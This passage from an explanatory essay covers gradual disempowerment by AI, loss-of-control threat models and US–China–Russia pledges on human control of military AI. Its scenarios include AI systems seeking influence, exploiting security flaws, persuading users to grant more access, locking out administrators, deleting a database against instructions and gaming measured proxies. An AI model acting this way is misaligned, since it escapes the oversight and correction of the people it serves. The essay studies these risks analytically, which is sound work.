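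The next premise is that AI would reduce the need for people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the workforce would threaten 40% of its revenue. If automated companies came to provide 90% of the revenue and people's work 10%, the same strike would threaten 5%. The strikers would have the same legal rights as before, but the government could ignore them much more easily. AI already does a growing share of the research inside AI companies. But no large economy has come close to running without most people's work, so for society as a whole this premise is still a forecast.

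Competition then penalises anyone who holds back from automating. If companies run by people make up 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while automated companies make up the other 10% and grow by 15%, the two groups will be about the same size after 24 years. After 50 years, the companies run by people will have less than 9% of the market, even though they have grown every year and no company has changed its policy.

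The premise that competition forces people to automate has the best evidence, since trading firms and the armies in Ukraine have already had to automate to keep up. Distrust adds to this pressure between states. Two governments that trusted each other could agree to keep people in certain jobs, but a government that expects its rival to cheat may automate its ministries and army first.

The shift could begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. These teams could win by working faster or more cheaply, even if their work fits human values less well. Important work would then gradually move away from what people want, although a person was involved in all of it.

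Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could act on existing bad incentives more effectively. A media company that earns money from viewing time already has a reason to make its programmes hard to switch off. Human editors may stop out of conscience or because they run out of ideas, but software trained to increase viewing time would have neither limit unless the company added one.

### How losses could reinforce one another

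Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose economic and political influence together, so they could not use one to make up for losing the other. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules. The state could come to depend on those companies for revenue and on AI to draft its laws. AI could also produce most of the news, entertainment and conversation from which people form their political views, including their views on how much to delegate to AI.

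Culture is the least familiar part of this argument. People now create and pass on nearly all ideas, so an idea that badly harms its holders tends to lose some of the people who would spread it. Duvenaud warns that ideas passed between machines would not have this limit. AI could plausibly shape culture without owning anything, since people with little money already influence the opinions of the rich. But nobody has shown that machine-made culture would come to harm human interests.

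How much influence people would lose depends on how strongly the three areas affect one another. Suppose AI directly removes 10 points of human influence, out of 100, from each of the economy, culture and the state. If each area also loses a fifth of what each of the other two has lost, the loss in each settles at about 17 points. If the fraction is two fifths, the loss settles at 50, and if it is half, the process continues until no influence is left. Schelling's calculation about nervous rivals with warning systems had the same structure.

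The links could also reduce the losses. If a loss in one area provokes people to win back a fifth of that amount in each of the others, the damage settles at about 7 points, less than AI caused directly. Nobody has measured the real links or established whether they increase or reduce the losses overall. The conclusion that people would lose nearly all their influence therefore depends on the conjecture that the losses would reinforce one another.

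### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

Kulveit and colleagues built on earlier work, including a 2019 account by the AI researcher Paul Christiano of a world that gets better at achieving whatever it can measure. A police force, for instance, can train AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, but the AI may do this by discouraging people from reporting crime rather than by preventing it. As AI improves, the gap between the measure and the real aim widens and becomes harder for people to notice. In the second half of Christiano's account, some systems learn to seek influence, and a war or other shock sets off many failures at once.

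AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies. Each company replaces its managers with AI because this makes it faster and more profitable. The companies come to trade mainly with one another, and their boards see rising profits but no longer understand the business well enough to intervene. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as clean water and farmland. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the story in an appendix and classes dangers of this type as systemic, because they can arise from interactions among many systems even when no single system behaves badly.

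Critch's scenario doesn't explain why shareholders would go on allowing their companies to destroy their own water supply. A company that stopped alone might lose its market to the others, but governments have often banned profitable pollution. The scenario works only if governments cannot see the problem, cannot agree on a ban or can no longer enforce one.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, describe a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Society could be in this state even while everything appears to work well.

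People could give up control themselves by putting AI into armed forces, power grids and AI research. They might misjudge the danger, accept it for the benefits or feel they have to keep up with a rival. An AI system could also exploit a security flaw or persuade its users to grant it more access. Stix and colleagues distinguish between the actions a system's surroundings make possible and the permissions people give it to take them. For example, an AI assistant connected to a payment system can spend money, but its owner can require approval for each purchase.

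The trigger would be a malfunction. This could be misalignment, in which the system pursues something its makers did not intend, or an ordinary fault, such as the one that led older GPT models to explain the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated string of characters. Solving misalignment would therefore not completely remove the danger.

Stix and colleagues grade the results by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterward.

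| Grade | Severity | Persistence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Economic damage below about $1.4 billion | Easy to stop at little or no cost | An AI system deletes a database after instructions not to change anything |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Possible to stop, perhaps at great cost | AI locks administrators out of systems that hospitals and ports need |
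| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible, affecting all of humanity | Impossible to stop | Human extinction |

The lowest boundary, adjusted for inflation, comes from an American government study of national emergencies. Stix and colleagues do not count a deviation as a loss of control, although it may be an early warning of one.

The grades are based on a small sample. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Of those 12, eight were bounded and four were strict. They also used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so a fault that costs $100 billion in an hour and then stops would get the same persistence score as one that does $100 billion of damage over ten years. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for this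 method.

They argue that a society that remains vulnerable will probably lose control eventually. If the chance of a serious malfunction is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. But this assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If engineers reduced it by a tenth every year, the total risk would stay below 10% however long the society stayed vulnerable. Part of the conclusion also follows from the definition, since a society counts as vulnerable only if a malfunction would be enough to cause a loss of control.

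They advise avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible, by giving each system only the access its task requires. They doubt these restrictions will last, because they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them. If the restrictions fail, society would have to prevent harm indefinitely through monitoring, testing and emergency plans, and reassess the danger whenever a system or its use changed.

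### What people need in order to keep control

Chin and colleagues start with what people are trying to achieve. They would therefore notice that a city had quietly lost control of its benefits office sooner than someone measuring damage, who would miss it until something expensive happened. Control, in their account, needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and it has three further requirements. People must be able to choose goals and change them later. They need enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of each part of a system must fit those of the whole.

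The city could fail on any of these points:

- It wants to change who qualifies for benefits, but nobody on its staff can rewrite the software.
- Its reports show how quickly the software handles claims and not how many it wrongly refuses.
- It can switch the whole system off but cannot correct one type of decision.
- It wants fair decisions, while the contractor has trained the software to cut costs.

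The software has not taken control of anything in any of these cases. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if the AI gains nothing. They conclude that AI far short of superintelligence could cause such losses, and that they have been possible for a long time.

The definition is so broad that examples are easy to find, but most of them are small and reversible. A council that has lost control of one office still controls the rest of the city and can hire another contractor. The account can show which part of control is failing, but Chin and colleagues do not use it to estimate how likely humanity is to lose control permanently. It also helps explain why separate losses could add up. The council needs accurate reports to notice a problem, staff who understand the software to correct it, and working courts to hold the contractor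 to its promises. If software runs all of these and they fail together, the council has no independent way to recover.

### Smaller wars

Most research on war and advanced AI concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues test whether non-great-power conflicts make a great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over AI.

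Kempkey and colleagues have the most evidence for the first. Their simplest model multiplies the number of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm the crisis fail. As an invented example, suppose that ten wars a year could draw in great powers on opposite sides, that 30% do, and that 5% of those escalate. If diplomacy stops 80% of these escalations, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.03 a year. If faster weapons and false information reduce diplomacy's success rate to 40%, the number triples to 0.09. Kempkey and colleagues themselves give only verbal judgements, and they explain that "likely" and "highly likely" refer to whether a risk will rise, not by how much.

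On terrorism, they point to skills that spread from war zones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. People reportedly linked to cartels have since joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports. So far, human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI.

The third hypothesis is the most relevant to gradual loss of control, and Kempkey and colleagues call it their most speculative. A government losing a war might use a system before testing it properly. In a long war, a weak state may also run short of officials and let AI take over intelligence, coordination and some decisions. Once the fighting ends, the state may not have enough trained people to take the work back. If the system misbehaved, outsiders might not notice, might not be able to tell whether AI was the cause, and might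 have no safe or lawful way to switch the system off.

Each of these steps is plausible but has little direct evidence. Kempkey and colleagues consider this part of their work too uncertain even for rough calculation and recommend further research. The danger arises only if the fighters can obtain AI capable enough to escape control. Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption, and that satellite images may make war zones easier to observe.

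### Could owners and voters take power back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do in trouble. Every feedback makes matters worse in the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička expects people to organise, strike, pass laws and fight, which could slow AI, divert it or reverse its spread in some countries. In the calculation about the economy, culture and the state, this would mean that some of the links limit the damage.

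People who own shares in automated companies would have an income without working, and governments could tax the companies and share out the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society could deal with the problems as they emerge. A slow process gives people more time to react than a sudden takeover.

However, ownership is less secure than it looks because it depends on a state to enforce it. Someone who can still work can recover from losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not be able to, and in a fully automated economy nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Voters would likewise depend on officials, police and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and a government with automated police would have less reason to fear voters' anger. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while institutions still need people, but at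 that stage the benefits of AI are obvious and the harm is only predicted.

The British monarchy offers evidence both for and against theories of gradual loss. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say over taxes or spending, so formal power can long outlast effective power. But Parliament's supporters executed one English king in 1649 and drove out another in 1688, so the kings did not lose their power through convenient delegations that nobody noticed. If people defend their position as hard as those kings did, they may not lose control gradually or quietly.

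Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour can cause a run on a solvent bank. A revolt at that stage might preserve human control, but a government that feared one might automate its security forces sooner.

### Would AI that follows instructions prevent the problem?

Many critics of the theory think that it depends on AI failing to do what people want. If everyone had a capable and obedient assistant, it could tell them whether a decision would reduce their power later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be "a grave mistake". It puts gradual disempowerment at about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration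 of power among a few people, though this is one writer's guess and not a calculation.

Past experience with software gives the critics some support. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the opposing case, in which AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people therefore leave most decisions to it, and they then lose control of the future. But it also gives the counterargument that people have not generally been disempowered by owning software that is far better than they are at a task. For example, a navigation program chooses the route, but the driver still decides where to go.

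However, the driver can tell whether the car has reached the right place. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. The child has no trustworthy adult to ask and cannot tell an honest candidate from one who is good at interviews. AI that really followed instructions would solve this problem, but people would need a way to know they had it.

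Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that obedience is enough, because an AI system may obey an institution rather than the people that institution is supposed to serve. A tax office's AI could faithfully collect as much as possible, and a company's AI could faithfully increase its profits. Duvenaud argues that ordinary competition could produce a race to the bottom even among people whose personal AIs served them perfectly. Each assistant might correctly advise its owner to hand over more control, because an owner who refused alone would fall behind. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats disempowerment as possible even if nobody builds AI that seeks power.

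The critics can answer that capable assistants would also help their owners negotiate an agreement to all hold back. How well that would work depends on whether people could trust each other's promises. If it failed and the AI obeyed only the few people who owned the most of it, they would gain power and everyone else would lose it. Most people would then have as little influence as the theory predicts, even though humanity as a whole would not have lost control to machines.

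### Does competition punish unreliable AI?

Kempkey and colleagues note that people at war may become more cautious about new technology, because a weapon that fails can lose a battle. They may therefore choose a slower but reliable system. Businesses have similar reasons for caution, since customers leave a bank whose software loses their money. If safer systems also perform better, competition would reward companies that keep control of their AI, and the theory's account of competitive pressure would be wrong or at least incomplete.

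Competition discourages some failures, especially those that appear quickly and hurt whoever caused them, but it is much less effective when the harm comes late or falls on others. For example, a company might save £10 million a year by removing human checks on its AI, but create a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost the company £200 million and everyone else £5 billion. The company's expected loss would be £2 million a year, so it would gain by removing the checks, even though everyone else's expected loss would be £50 million a year. A government could change the decision by making the company pay for all the damage. But if rival countries did not do the same, their companies would keep the £10 million advantage, and the government might come under pressure to relax its rule.

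## Agreements to keep humans in control

A government that wants people to control its weapons may still automate them if it expects its rivals to automate theirs. Rivals can try to relieve this pressure by promising each other that humans will make the most important decisions. Britain, China, France and the United States have made such promises about nuclear weapons, but none has accepted inspections to verify that it is keeping them.

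### What governments have promised

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear use. China and the United States held official talks on AI in May 2024. Those talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus, but six months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two statements cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments find it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide on a launch, but have not formally renounced doing so.

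Official talks on AI between the two countries then lapsed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed to restart them. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit.

The table below separates what governments put in writing from what an official later described. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the wording from 2024 and September 2026. The wording from Shenzhen comes from the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term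 for AI.

| Date | Who | Operative words | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France, United States | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Written account of a meeting |
| September 2026 | China | "AI must be kept under human control" | Written account of a meeting |
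| September 2026 | United States | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | White House fact sheet |
| 19 November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | Joint statement |
| 20 November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Television interview |

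The Chinese and American accounts of the September meeting differ. Lonergan takes the sentence on human control from the Chinese account, while the American passages she quotes mention only the dialogue and the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

The joint statement from Shenzhen began a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association found no steps in it towards limiting arsenals or managing those risks, and its account mentions no clause on AI. The evidence of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI therefore comes from other accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said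 the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent described something more specific, an agreement about military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview, one in which humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and another that covers only "major" operations. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, might break the first version but would probably be allowed under the second. Without a written text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

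### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have made less progress on promises about conventional weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so one government can block a text. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and even if the whole group accepted a draft, governments would still have to turn it into a treaty and join it before it bound them.

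The General Assembly in New York can pass resolutions without consensus, but they do not bind governments. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations. The United States voted against a similar resolution in November 2025.

Governments also mean different things by human control. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. But in a 2022 paper, China's description of unacceptable autonomous weapons included the condition that nobody could stop them once they had started. A ban based on that description might not cover a weapon that chose its own targets if someone could still switch it off.

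American policy does not ban autonomous weapons either. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level of judgement can vary with the weapon and the situation. It therefore allows the Pentagon to build weapons that would break the stricter version of the agreement Bessent said the two presidents had made.

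### What the nuclear pledges leave out

The statement by Biden and Xi covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software could detect an attack, rate the warning, compare possible responses and recommend one, and a president who approved the recommendation would still have made the decision. People also had the final say during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the danger came from incorrect information on their computers. The 2022 statement is broader because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, but it does not specify which kinds of analysis are critical.

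The United States already uses AI in this earlier work. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

The command uses it to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball warns that this speed may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. None of this violates the 2024 statement.

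The pledges also allow launch on warning and predelegation to officers, because a person still gives the order in both cases. Even Perimeter would comply if its bunker crew makes the final choice, as the best evidence suggests it does.

Another gap concerns attacks that don't use nuclear weapons. If an automated cyber weapon disabled the computers of a rival's nuclear command, the rival might think that a nuclear strike was about to follow and fire while it still could. A machine would then have started the crisis even though people controlled every nuclear weapon on both sides.

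### Why each side gains from the other's restraint

A human check on one country's weapons also protects its rival. Suppose a false alarm would make an automated launch system fire once in 1,000 years on average, and an officer would catch nine out of ten such errors. Adding the officer reduces the rival's danger to one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. The rival gains this protection whether or not it trusts the country that provides it. Brookings (2026), an American research institution, says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained the talks it has run between American and Chinese experts since 2019.

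A country can want its rival to keep a promise without having a reason to keep its own. Suppose that when one country automates a weapon, it and its rival each lose 3 points from the added risk of accidents. The weapon's speed also gives the country a military advantage worth some number of points, and the rival loses the same number. If both automate, their advantages cancel out.

If the advantage is worth 2 points, a country that automates alone gains 2 and loses 3, so it is better off keeping its promise even if nobody is watching. If the advantage is worth 4 points, a country that automates alone gains 1 point overall and its rival loses 7. The rival can then reduce its loss to 6 by automating too. Both countries end up 6 points worse off than if they had both kept their promises, but neither can safely keep its promise alone.

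For a country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack, nuclear launch probably resembles the first case, because the country would gain little from automating launch and a mistake could destroy it. Drones that keep working under jamming are closer to the second. A promise without inspections is therefore most believable where the temptation to break it is weakest. It can still be useful there, because a rival may have wrongly believed the temptation was strong.

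### Why the promises are hard to verify

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector because their warheads were arranged differently and gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test, because no physical measurement shows what a program will do. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet provide evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

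Inspectors would find it hard to keep track of a program even if they fully understood it. They could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching code on a later visit would show that the file had not changed, but not that the armed forces would use it in a war. Installing a different program may take minutes, while rebuilding a destroyed missile takes months. The United States and Russia faced a similar problem in 1994, when they promised to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Neither could check the other's computers, and either could have restored the old targets within minutes.

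It is also easier to confirm that a human approval step exists than to judge whether it gives people real control. An inspector could watch an officer press a button in an exercise, but would not learn how long officers spend on each decision in a war. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved targets in about 20 seconds would pass an inspection that checked only whether a person had approved them. Records of how often officers refuse would be of limited help, because an officer who never refuses may have an excellent system or may not be checking its recommendations.

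To judge whether the officers had effective control, inspectors would need to know what the officers saw, which would reveal what the sensors can detect and what might fool them. A rival could use this knowledge to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz expected secrecy about such details to stop a government from proving that it had automated its nuclear launch. Proving that it has not done so is even harder, because the automated system could be running on a computer the inspectors had not seen.

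Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that AI changes faster than treaties can. Perry World House considers both obstacles real but often overstated. Armed forces take years to adopt a new technology, so an agreement would not go out of date with each new model. Companies also publish some of their testing standards, which governments could refer to without revealing secret programmes.

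### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan proposes to judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She argues that they are not arms control because they don't limit AI or include verification or enforcement. A confidence-building measure succeeds if it stops one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if the two remain rivals. Lonergan thinks this is realistic because both governments compete over AI and also fear its effect on nuclear decisions. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation.

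Two participants in the Brookings talks made more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), which AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. This would fill part of the gap in the nuclear pledges. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the target country could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

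Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so they cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation.

Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the first action was an accident, or that they were still investigating it. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

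The United States and China already have a military hotline, but its record is discouraging. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials will not speak to the United States until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An exchange between automated systems could be over in minutes. A hotline would help only if both governments let duty officers share basic facts without waiting for permission.

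A broader objection is that a promise without verification changes little, because a government that intends to keep people in control will do so anyway, and one that intends to cheat will sign regardless. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. An unverified promise can also do harm if the honest side relies on it and becomes less vigilant.

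The Cold War also offers evidence that rivals can keep agreements they cannot fully verify. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal dangerous manoeuvres. They had no inspectors, but their officers met every year to go through complaints, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty or inspections. Both sides carried out much of what they had promised, although neither could fully confirm what the other had done.

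The naval agreement worked partly because a captain could see at once whether the other ship was following the rules, whereas nobody can see from outside whether a person or a program approved a strike. The agreement is therefore a better precedent for an incident channel, whose failures both sides would notice, than for a general promise of human control. But even a correct message can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

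### Machines that both sides could trust

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, robots enforce peace between planets that do not trust each other. Real attempts to share a machine have given it less power. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, for example, the American and Soviet governments accepted a neutron detector's readings as evidence, but people decided how to respond.

In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists worked on a device that could check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. It would measure an object's radiation, compare it with an agreed standard and show only whether the object passed, an arrangement called an information barrier. The host country fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time.

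Random selection can reduce the inspectors' worry. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and take others apart. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors will find out as soon as they open one, provided they can recognise the change. The chance that they use a rigged device is only one in ten if the host has rigged just one.

A similar device in a command centre could report whether officers had spent at least a minute on each approval, without revealing the targets. But an officer could wait out the minute without checking anything. The device would also monitor only the system it was attached to, so a government could send its real orders through another one.

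After their 1973 war, Egypt and Israel shared a monitoring system in the Sinai desert. From 1976, American civilians operated sensors around two mountain passes there and reported unauthorised movements to both sides. The sensors could detect a vehicle, but people had to work out whose it was and whether it had broken the agreement. Each country also kept its own surveillance station, so neither had to rely completely on the Americans. The arrangement needed an outside power that both countries would accept, and the United States and China would struggle to find one for a similar agreement on AI.

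Giving a shared machine the power to enforce an agreement would be much riskier than letting it only report. If it could disable a country's weapons or impose a penalty, a faulty sensor or a forged signal could leave an innocent country defenceless. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a form of enforcement that needs no shared machine, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Governments keep the decision, but they must judge from uncertain intelligence whether the rival has gone too far, and a mistake could start the conflict they feared.

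A shared machine would reduce distrust without creating a new dependence only under demanding conditions:

- Each side's own experts can examine the hardware and software, and choose at random which copies to use.
- The machine covers every important way of breaking the agreement, or inspectors can cover the rest.
- People on both sides can understand how it reached a result and challenge it.
- A fault or an alarm leads to a call or an inspection, with no automatic penalty.
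- Either side can stop using the machine without becoming easier to attack.

A simple radiation detector can meet most of these conditions. An advanced AI system would have trouble with the first and third, because its makers cannot fully explain its decisions. The last condition could also weaken over time. If the machine worked well for twenty years, both governments might close their own monitoring stations to save money and let their inspectors retire. They would still have the right to leave the agreement but no other way to know what their rival was doing.
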